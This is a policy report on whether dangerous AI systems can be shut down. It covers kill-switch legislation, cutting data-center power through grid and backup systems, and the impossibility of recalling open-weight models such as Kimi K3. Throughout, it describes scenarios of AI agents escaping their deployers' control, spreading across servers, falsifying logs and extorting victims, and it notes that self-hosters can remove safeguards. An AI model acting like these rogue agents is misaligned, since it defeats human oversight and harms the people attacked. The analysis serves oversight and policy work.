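A shutdown protocol can be called "verified" only if someone has checked it. California recently passed laws to set standards for organizations that assess AI systems and to create a register of AI auditors, and Newsom's order told agencies to speed up this work. But AI companies usually choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report suggests that state officials might assign the auditors instead.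 An auditor the company did not choose could insist on watching and timing the shutdown of a real model, which would be much better verification than reading the protocol.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

The table compares the main powers by whether they could have applied to the July attack if it had happened within each government's jurisdiction.

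| Power | Who gives the order | Could it have applied in July? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Probably not, since testing before release is exempt | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion and revenue test | In a House committee |
| Sobel's clause | UK minister | Very doubtful, because the public had no access to the main model | Not adopted by the Commons |
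| Clement-Jones's clause | UK minister | Only if the risk was catastrophic | Proposed in the Lords, opposed by the government |
| California's report | State officials | Only if OpenAI had refused to act | Recommendation |

### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier criticized kill-switch proposals in Lawfare in October, when half of American adults wanted AI development paused, according to a poll they cite. Lawmakers under that sort of pressure may settle for a bill with a reassuring name. Klaassen and Frazier find it unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when. H.R. 9917 is specific about who would use it but less clear about what it would shut off, and its broad definition of loss of control largely lets the secretary decide when.

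Political abuse of this power is a serious worry in 2026, because a federal court found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. H.R. 9917 would require companies to report their models' misbehavior to a political appointee, who could use a minor incident as an excuse for an order. The bill's main safeguards are court review and a report to Congress, but the report has no deadline and an order has no expiry date. Congress could easily add both. For example, an order could lapse after a week unless a judge renewed it.

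Supporters can reply that officials already have powers they could misuse, and that those powers come with fewer rules. Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper made the same argument in 2010, when critics called their cybersecurity bill, which never passed, an internet kill switch. They pointed out that Section 706 already gave the president broader authority over communications than their bill would. But H.R. 9917 would leave the older powers in place, so a government that disliked the bill's safeguards could use an export control instead. The reply would be much stronger if the bill made its own procedure the only lawful way to order an American company to switch off a model.

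Officials may also be wrong. A mistaken order could stop a service that hospitals rely on, and H.R. 9917 offers no compensation. Suspending every order until a court rules would prevent many such mistakes, but it would also make the power useless against an agent that can take over a network overnight. A better compromise is to make orders binding immediately and have a court review them very quickly. The bill does only half of this, since orders take effect at once but the court has no deadline.

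The complaint about unclear triggers applies most to the newest plans. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgment rather than measurement. It advises companies to write down observable warning signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and to name the person who decides. Legislators could do the same. But if a trigger depends on measured harm, nobody can show $100 million of damage until most of it has happened. An observable warning sign could justify a short pause, while a longer one would require stronger evidence.

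Security experts worry that a kill switch would give attackers a new target. Even if a company's staff carry out an order with controls they need anyway, an attacker who forged a convincing order might persuade the company to cut off its own customers. The British clauses require a secure channel and regular practice in using it, while H.R. 9917 requires neither.

Companies would also send the Department of Homeland Security confidential reports on how their models had evaded control. The bill exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption would not protect them from hackers.

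## Cutting the electricity to a data center

If a company won't obey a shutdown order, or can't carry one out, officials could go to its electricity supplier to have the power cut. This is the fourth premise of the unplugging argument, and Barack Obama joked about it when he said he wanted somebody to stay close to the power cord. But engineers design data centers to keep computing when the high-voltage lines that supply them lose power, and US electricity law gives officials very few grounds for cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

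### How a large data center gets its power

A large data center usually takes electricity from the transmission grid at more than 100,000 volts. A substation on or beside the site lowers the voltage, and heavy breakers divide the supply among the buildings. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics that take over when the incoming voltage sags or fails. Smaller breakers then feed each row of servers. The UPS batteries last only minutes, so most large sites also have backup generators, usually diesel.

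Some operators run fully fault-tolerant data centers, which duplicate the power supply, the cooling and even the AI hardware, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

The utility controls the breakers on the grid side of a data center, before the batteries and generators. Opening one of those breakers makes the site switch to them for power. Opening the breakers between the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the servers would stop the computing at once, but those breakers belong to the data-center operator.

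### From the first second to the third day

Suppose the utility opens its breaker without the operator's help. The table gives typical times, which vary a good deal between sites.

| Time after the grid supply fails | What powers the servers | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The first milliseconds | UPS batteries | A fault in the UPS |
| 10 seconds to a minute | Generators, as they start and take over | Generators that don't start |
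| 5 to 15 minutes | Generators | Nothing, unless the generators failed and the batteries are now empty |
| 1 to 2 days | Fuel stored on the site | Empty tanks |
| After that | Fuel brought by truck | Late or blocked deliveries |

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of stored fuel, and many operators keep more. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies* said data centers usually have 4 to 5 minutes of battery power and 24 to 48 hours of diesel. The comment is weak evidence, but its figures fit ordinary design practice.

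The same reader wrote that some new data centers for inference have no generators. Cutting the grid supply to one of those would stop it within minutes. However, operators leave out the generators because another site can take over the work, so the model would probably keep answering requests from there.

Accidents in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, have tested backup systems on a large scale. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a transmission line fault disturbed the voltage in Dominion Energy's service area, and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, though nobody had ordered the data centers off the grid. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer that PJM Interconnection has experienced. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Utility Dive reported that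 total demand on PJM's system fell by 3.8 percent, in two waves. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, wrote that the drop took seconds.

To the utility, this looked much like a successful mass disconnection, but the generators inside the buildings were running. PJM measured only electricity, so some servers may have failed without showing up in its measurements, but these sites had prepared for a sudden loss of grid power.

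Abruptly cutting off a very large customer can endanger the grid. Power plants keep producing electricity that nobody is using, which pushes up voltage and frequency for everyone else. In July 2024, 60 Virginia data centers disconnected at once and left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts. According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, grid operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent cascading outages. An official who wanted to disconnect a gigawatt-sized campus would have to warn the grid operator first or risk causing blackouts nearby.

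PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) describes a November PJM filing that would require computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to stay on the grid during small disturbances. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones within about a year. The rules would prevent accidental switches to backup generators, but a site could still use its generators after a deliberate cutoff.

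Fuel limits how long a data center can hold out on its own generators. A diesel generator produces roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon. A site drawing 340 megawatts, as much as the computing equipment at the Memphis data center that runs Claude, would burn about 24,000 gallons an hour, or about 65 tanker trucks a day. Police could stop the deliveries by closing a road. Five megawatts is more than enough to run a dangerous agent, and a site that size would need only about one truck a day, so it could hold out far more easily.

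Cooling is another physical weakness. American Security Project reports that larger facilities can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, and that a cooling failure can cause cascading shutdowns and destroy equipment. Shutting off the water might therefore stop some sites with ample diesel. It would work badly at sites that recirculate their water, and it might damage servers that someone wanted to examine afterward.

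### Data centers with their own power plants

Colossus, the computer in the 1970 film, had its own nuclear reactor. Data center developers have also begun to build private power plants, mostly because connecting to the grid can take years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate power on site. Far fewer plan to use it as their main supply. Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks 12 such projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts.

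A utility cannot disconnect a site that is fully off the grid. But most of the power plants at such sites burn gas, which usually arrives through a pipeline that needs permits. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing as part of a joint initiative with OpenAI. According to Axios, the decision could contribute to years of delay. Rejecting a pipeline can hold up an unfinished data center, but once a plant is running, someone would need a legal reason to close the valve, and the site might have another source of power. When a smaller off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators, and residents complained of burning lungs.

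Many of these off-grid projects may never work as planned. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that off-grid power is "a flimsy way to deploy AI", and a data center in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment. The Memphis site first ran on mobile gas turbines and later connected to the grid. If the utility cut it off, the site might just go back to running on turbines, provided enough of them are still there.

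### Brown University's finding

The most direct study of this premise is the Brown University white paper whose six-rung ladder appeared earlier. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the electricity quickly, even if the United States determined tomorrow that an AI had escaped its deployer's control and that there was no other way to stop it.

They consider a middling case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify but its developer cannot shut it down. They don't use an emergency that threatens civilization because officials facing one might simply disregard the legal obstacles. Their example is the licensed model that a mid-sized firm turns into a hacking agent. The agent later begins to extract money from its victims under the guise of consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending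 against it.

The agent runs in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. The utility's breaker serves the whole building, so opening it would put every tenant on backup power, including any hospital or payroll company, and the agent would keep running. The building's operator could switch off only the firm's racks in a few minutes, but it would have to believe the accusation and risk a lawsuit from a paying customer whose own records show nothing wrong.

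Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail today, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connections. Locating the agent is harder than the size of AI data centers suggests, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. The places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

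Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private companies refuse to act. They also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies fairly well to the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets out the secretary's powers at length but relies on the company to carry out the order.

How much the legal delay matters depends on the agent. In the paper's example, the agent works undetected for several weeks, so a day spent getting a court order would be a small part of the lost time. The delay would have mattered more against the agents that spread through Hugging Face within hours. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

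### Who may disconnect a large customer

Utilities routinely disconnect customers. Their terms of service, which state regulators generally approve, let them cut off a customer that has ignored its bills, stolen electricity or installed dangerous equipment. If the danger is immediate, the utility can usually act without notice. Many building codes also let a local official order a disconnection to remove an immediate hazard to life or property.

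These rules were written with faulty wiring and burning buildings in mind. A utility's lawyers would hesitate to apply them to a data center that has sound wiring but is being used to harm people in another state. The rules fit one kind of AI emergency much better. The American Security Project warns that attackers could manipulate a data center's workload to make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, possibly setting off failures across the grid. A customer that did this would be endangering the utility's own system, which is a familiar reason for disconnection.

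State regulators could rewrite the terms of service to cover AI emergencies, though that normally takes months of proceedings. The federal government has limited power here. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, but the Federal Power Act gives it no authority over retail sales, including a utility's sale of electricity to a data center.

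#### PJM's proposal

To deal with a shortage of electricity, PJM had planned to order cuts in large customers' demand itself. Other parties questioned whether it had the authority, and PJM (2026) explained in June that it had changed the plan to avoid long litigation. Under the revised plan, PJM would tell a utility how many megawatts to shed in its area, and the utility would have 10 minutes to do it. The states would set the priorities among customers. PJM would not instruct any data center directly.

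PJM filed a more developed version with FERC on August 13. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would create a registry of all customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, recording their location, backup generation and fuel. Before cutting off households, utilities facing dangerously low supplies would reduce the demand of new large customers that had not brought enough generation of their own. According to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, such cuts would start in June 2027, and PJM would compensate the customers.

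PJM, the largest grid operator in the US, said it does not currently have the authority to curtail power to these data centers and would need the cooperation of state governments, according to a Reuters report that Slashdot quoted. So it cannot disconnect a data center on its own even to prevent a blackout, which is its main job. It would have a much weaker case for disconnecting one because of a model's behavior.

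Even with every state's cooperation, the plan wouldn't stop an AI, because customers with backup generators could switch to them. PJM would count that as a success, since it only needs the demand to leave the grid.

#### Texas's disconnection law

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers that can draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during a power shortage severe enough to require blackouts. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers. It also lets ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, require large customers to either start their backup generators or reduce their use during a grid emergency. Some commentators have called the disconnection equipment a kill switch.

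The cutoff under Texas law is the closest thing in US electricity law to the switch in the films, because it is installed in advance and can be used without the customer's agreement. Texas also has fewer disputes over jurisdiction, since FERC has little authority over ERCOT's grid. But officials can use the law only during an electricity shortage, so they could not use it against a rogue agent at other times. Cutting the grid supply also doesn't turn off the data center's own generators.

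The requirement to install disconnection equipment does not cover older sites. Large customers that had gone through ERCOT's connection process already had 5,728 megawatts in operation in February 2026, according to a conference presentation published by NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Most of that load had presumably connected before the deadline. Projects with another 3,058 megawatts had approval to switch on but were not yet running.

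#### The Energy Department's emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the secretary of energy an emergency power when there is a sudden rise in demand for electricity, or a shortage of electricity or of the facilities to produce and carry it. The secretary may then require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" will best meet the emergency. A lawyer might argue that an AI attack on power plants causes such a shortage. It would be harder to justify cutting off a data center, because the statute lets the secretary require electricity, and ordering a blackout at one address would go against that purpose.

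The department used this power on data centers repeatedly in 2026. A January order let PJM direct them to run their backup generators as a last resort until the end of the month (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). Utility Dive described a three-day order in May as permission to curtail sites that had backup generation.

In late June, with a heat wave on the way, PJM asked for the same authority again in its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026). This time it wanted the order to make clear that utilities could help bring the generators online, "including by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers". The secretary granted a first order and then extended it in the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). The four-day extension let PJM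 call on utilities to carry it out as needed but didn't mention disconnection. It exempted backup generators at hospitals, 911 call centers, defense sites and similar facilities.

PJM never had to use it. On the evening of July 2, PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes but never required them to do so, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), which monitors reliability in part of PJM's region.

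These orders show that the government can arrange for data centers to be disconnected from the grid in about 15 minutes if the legal work is done beforehand. But disconnecting a data center from the grid does not necessarily shut it down. The July order required the generators to run, so a site that fully complied would have kept computing.

A separate part of the Federal Power Act, added in 2015, might apply if an AI attacked the grid. Once the president has declared a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, for up to 15 days at a time. Disconnecting the data center running the AI could arguably be such a measure. Such an order would be much harder to justify against an AI that was stealing from banks.

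The table summarizes the main powers. A court order appears for comparison, because it can reach equipment that the utility doesn't control.

| Who could act | On what grounds | Would the computing stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Unpaid bills, dangerous equipment, disturbance of the grid | Only when the backup power runs out |
| Building official | Immediate hazard to life or property | Yes, if the order includes the generators |
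| Utilities at PJM's request, as proposed | Shortage of electricity | Not at sites with generators |
| Utilities in Texas | Shortage severe enough for blackouts | Not at sites with generators |
| Secretary of energy, section 202(c) | Shortage of electricity or facilities | No, the 2026 orders told generators to run |
| Secretary of energy, grid security emergency | Attack on the grid | Possibly, but nobody has tried it |
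| Court | A successful legal claim | Yes, if the order covers every power source |

### The case for electricity as a safety lever

Some people who work on AI safety think energy deserves more attention than this record suggests. A developer can copy a model in minutes but can't move a 500-megawatt campus. The site needs land, transformers, cooling, a grid connection or a pipeline, and approvals from several authorities, most of them years before it opens. Regulators could use those approvals to ask who will use the site, what critical services would depend on it, and how its operator would shut down the servers and the generators together.

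Governments have already singled out cryptocurrency miners for limits on electricity use. In Québec, the public utility can make miners cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off the country's miners during an electricity shortage. The purpose in both places was to save electricity, but a utility could write a similar condition into an AI company's contract for safety reasons.

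Supporters also argue that physical controls fail for different reasons than software does. An agent that has stolen passwords and falsified logs cannot close a breaker that an electrician has opened and padlocked. It would have to persuade or deceive the people on the site, which takes time and gives them a chance to notice. This is a good argument for manual breakers, but a weaker one for the networked systems that control power and cooling in many data centers, since the American Security Project reports that operators still widely use industrial control software with known flaws.

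The argument for cutting the electricity is strongest for training the largest models. A training run can occupy most of a big site for weeks or months, few other sites could take it over at short notice, and regulators can locate the site. Refusing or delaying a grid connection could slow the site's construction by years, and interrupting the power during a run would significantly delay the developer. The argument also applies, less strongly, to a public service that needs hundreds of megawatts, since the developer could move some of the work elsewhere but not all of it.

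Cutting the electricity to a data center works badly against a single dangerous agent. A server with eight high-end GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site just under PJM's proposed 50-megawatt threshold could run about 4,000 such servers after allowing for cooling. If each instance of a large model needed two servers, the site could run about 2,000 instances without appearing in the registry. Lowering the threshold would cover many ordinary data centers and still miss an agent running on a few rented machines.

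Control over the electricity supply is most useful before a data center opens, when regulators can attach conditions and a refusal harms nobody who already depends on the service. In an emergency, cutting the grid connection won't shut the site down quickly unless someone also disables its backup batteries and generators.

Policy is moving toward making data centers harder to stop. The American Security Project calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because government agencies, banks and hospitals increasingly rely on AI. It wants more backup systems, including standby sites hundreds of miles apart, and wants the federal government to designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure. It notes that no federal agency is currently responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. These measures would help hospitals during a storm, but the same backup equipment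 would keep a rogue agent running after the utility cut the power.

A critical-infrastructure designation could require data center operators to prepare both to keep the power on and to cut it. They would keep their redundant supplies and install manual breakers between the backup power and each group of servers. During a drill, an inspector could then have the operator switch off one group, check that it stayed off when the generators started, and confirm that a hospital's servers in the next room were still running.

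## Open-weight models and copies that cannot be recalled

Officials can stop the copies of a model in a data center by cutting every source of power to the building. But the fifth premise of the unplugging argument is that nothing keeps running or restarts elsewhere, which also requires that someone who takes their orders can reach every other copy. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because the developer has let anyone download a copy.

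### What publishing the weights does

A developer publishes weights by putting the files on a site such as Hugging Face, from which people download them to their own computers. Each download is a complete copy that runs without an account, a key or an internet connection. If the developer changed its mind or went bankrupt, the copy would work as before. The controls that stop a hosted model all act on servers that these copies don't use.

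The developer also loses the ability to repair its model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an assessment of advanced AI with contributions from more than 100 experts, point out that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once. People who run an open-weight model may never install the corrected version.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files put them back online, as the license allowed.

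### Kimi K3 in figures

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on July 27. In November it published an improved version, K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the largest open-source model in the world.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the files, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the model, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Only 104 billion are active at a time, which makes the model cheaper to run than its size suggests. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services. That fits on one portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

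Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips to serve K3 to many customers at once. One server with eight high-end Nvidia chips has enough memory to hold the model, and Dell lists such a server as compatible. It would cost far more than a hobbyist could afford, but a university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could buy one or rent one by the hour. It would use too little electricity for a utility to notice.

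Moonshot's page gives no download or derivative counts, so figures for other models have to serve as a guide. In spring 2026, the Hugging Face listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released in January, showed 5.35 million downloads. The best figures on derivatives are for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Hugging Face report from August, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 added every day. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives and more than 3 billion downloads in six months.

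Most of this traffic involves models much smaller than K3. theCUBE Research reports that, among downloads where the model's size is known, 83 percent are of models with fewer than one billion parameters and about 1 percent are of models with more than 100 billion. So the models with the most copies are generally those people would have the least reason to recall.

### How many operators a shutdown would have to reach

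The table gives three guesses for how many people will keep a full copy of K3 and how many of them will be able to run it, assuming it spreads about as widely as K2.5 did. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and automated systems may fetch the same files every time they start a new server, so 5.35 million downloads represent far fewer people. Many of those who keep a full copy lack the hardware to run it.

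| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads for every person or organization that keeps a full copy | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Holders of a full copy | About 500 | About 5,000 | About 50,000 |
| Share of holders who run it | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Separate operators | About 50 | About 1,000 | About 16,000 |

The estimate may be too high for K3, which is harder to run than K2.5, or too low, because it leaves out derivatives and copies that people got from other sites or from each other. The middle column is only a plausible guess.

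The conclusion doesn't depend much on which column is right. Shutting down Claude would mean reaching Anthropic, a few cloud providers and the customers that hold private copies, and Anthropic knows who most of these are. Even in the low case, shutting down K3 would mean reaching about 50 operators, probably in several countries, with no list of their names. About 450 others who hold copies could start the model later.

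However, most people who use a model this large probably do so through a hosting company. One such company, Featherless AI, offers the model on its page *Kimi K3* (2026), and NVIDIA has it in its catalog. Ordering a dozen large hosts to stop offering the model might therefore end most of its use, even if most operators kept running it. That would help if the model were giving millions of people bad medical advice, but it would not stop a hacking agent on somebody's own server.

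### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of a copy that cannot be recalled depends on what it can do. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap seems to be larger for hacking, the ability that mattered most in the incidents of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the leading open model at hacking in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap for two earlier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured general ability instead and placed one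 of those two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

These estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Open models tend to do relatively well on public tests, which developers can prepare for, so the longer estimates may be more accurate. None of the estimates includes models that companies keep to themselves. Still, if the pattern holds, a capability that only closed models have today, and that their developers could withdraw, will be available within about four to eight months in open models that nobody can withdraw.

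### Removing files and ending licenses

The simplest remedy is to take the files off the sites that host them. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, because many people would give up if a search of Hugging Face found nothing. A motivated person can still get a copy from someone who stored or reposted it, and removal doesn't stop copies already running. It is most useful in the first hours after release, when few people have finished downloading a file as large as K3.

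Ending the license would take away the legal right to use the model, but this is hardly possible for K3. Moonshot AI's license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the weights free of charge, and it has no clause for recalling them. Its main conditions concern money and credit. For example, a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt from these conditions, so Moonshot has the least control over the private copies that are hardest to find.

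The license does require users to obey the law. Moonshot could presumably sue somebody who used K3 to break into hospitals, though a criminal case would be stronger. Other developers have kept more authority, such as Meta, whose Llama licenses let it end the agreement with users who break the terms and require them to delete the model. A large company's lawyers would make sure it complied, but an anonymous user could ignore the notice. If the model itself turned out to be dangerous, Meta could not use this right against users who had kept to the terms.

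### Orders to cloud providers and limits on chips

K3 needs expensive hardware that many of its operators must rent, and a government can give orders to the companies that rent it out. A provider that offers K3 as a ready-made service knows it is running the model and can stop within minutes. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover such a provider if it earned enough from the model, whereas SB 1047's shutdown duty would have covered only copies the developer controlled.

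A provider that only rents out bare machines would need a tip, or permission to inspect its customers' files, to learn that a customer was running K3. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources, which could at least narrow the search. Such an order would not bind a provider abroad or a company running K3 on its own server.

A government could also forbid people to use the model. K3's launch set off a debate in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). By mid-October the US had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases. A full ban would probably lead most American companies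 to delete their copies but have little effect on anyone else.

Limits on chip exports may delay future models, but they don't stop people who already have K3 and a server from running it. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that the limits may push the next major models from Z.ai and Moonshot into 2027, and that Moonshot expects the interval between its big releases to double. That could give other countries time to prepare. Companies may also get around the limits. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed.

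### Withholding release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control every copy, so any decision to withhold them has to come first. Moonshot ran K3 on its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and during that time it could have stopped the model much as Anthropic can stop Claude. AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability during that period. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well below that of the newest closed models. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Eleven days is a short time for such a decision, but testing before publication is much better than testing afterward.

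Developers have commercial reasons not to wait before publishing a model's weights. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own machines, which gives a developer short of chips a commercial reason to give up its off switch.

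Before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced the model's skill at attacking computers by cutting hacking material from the later stages of training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as safeguards added after training.

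Filtering seems to have had a modest effect. The available figures are Moonshot's own, as reported in an AI-written blog post, *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026). Moonshot tested its models on writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. An unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81.0 percent. K3, published three months earlier, had solved 33.3 percent. If these figures are right, Moonshot published a model that was far better at writing exploits than K3, and it can't recall either of them.

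### Stolen and leaked weights

A closed model can also end up on machines its developer doesn't control. In early 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks somebody, apparently with permission to have the files, had leaked them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, with little effect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centers could withstand the most capable attackers.

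Once a stolen model file has spread across the internet, it is as hard to recall as a published one. Before it spreads, though, the thief has a single copy and may want to keep it secret, particularly if the thief works for a government. Police who acted quickly could in principle seize the only machine that held it, and a court could order its destruction, since the thief never had a right to it. They have no such chance with a model that thousands of people have lawfully downloaded.

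Theft is worse in other respects, first because the developer may not know it has happened. The best closed models are months ahead of the open ones, and nobody will have reduced a stolen model's hacking skills for public release. A thief also has no reputation or license to protect.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. The White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models, though Hermes notes that the government published no evidence. If the accusation is true, K3 would still have some of Claude's abilities even if Anthropic switched off every copy of Claude.

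### The case against release

Critics argue that releasing a model's weights gives up the ability to restrict or withdraw it at the point when people know least about it. A developer can test for the dangers it has thought of, but users keep discovering new abilities for months. When users find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the developer restricts or withdraws the model, but if the weights are open, bad actors may simply learn what to try.

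Safeguards don't make up for the inability to recall a model, because users can remove them. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick questions well. The developer also can't watch for misuse. A hosted service can detect a customer who is attacking hospitals and close the account, but the publisher of an open model will probably learn of the attack from the news.

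Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went much further, calling a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", as quoted by Krywko. OpenAI sells access to closed models, which is a reason to be cautious about Ball's rhetoric but doesn't refute the argument about recall.

### The case for release

Defenders of open weights can point to the Hugging Face attack. According to Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with American media, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called a Chinese open model one of the main tools that helped stop the intruders. The work involved private data that his staff had to keep on their own machines, which ruled out a hosted model. They used a version that Nvidia had modified and redistributed, so they needed the same kind of derivative that makes recall impossible. Delangue said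 that banning such models would weaken the people who protect networks. The example is a good one, although his company makes its money from hosting open models.

Releasing a model's weights also lets more people oversee it. Outside researchers can study how the model works, test it for as long as they like and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues count this among the benefits but add that it doesn't guarantee anyone will find the flaws.

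Another argument for open models is about who controls the off switch. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) criticizes closed models for creating an oligopoly of a few companies and nations. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency promoting Chinese products, but people without that loyalty share the worry. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists a desire for greater control among the reasons people adopt open models. When the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, customers lost them overnight. A hospital in Brazil running an open model on its own server could have kept using it. The hospital would be protected because nobody could recall its copy, so no license or technical fix will provide that protection while keeping recall possible.

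The importance of protecting users from a shutdown by a supplier or a foreign government depends on the model. This protection is valuable for a model that summarizes documents, and being unable to recall such a model would hardly ever matter. But if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, most people would rather somebody were able to shut it down, even somebody they distrusted.

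Many defenders of open release therefore rely on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Hermes reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same exploit test, so publishing K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0 percent, may have given attackers little they didn't have. But the same reasoning could justify releasing DeepSeek's next model, with K3.1 Pro as part of the comparison. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable.

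A fixed limit would avoid that problem. Developers would freely publish the weights of models below a certain level of dangerous ability and keep the rest private, whatever their competitors had done. Somebody would have to choose the level and persuade developers in the United States and China to respect it, since a single defector could publish a model that the others had agreed to withhold.

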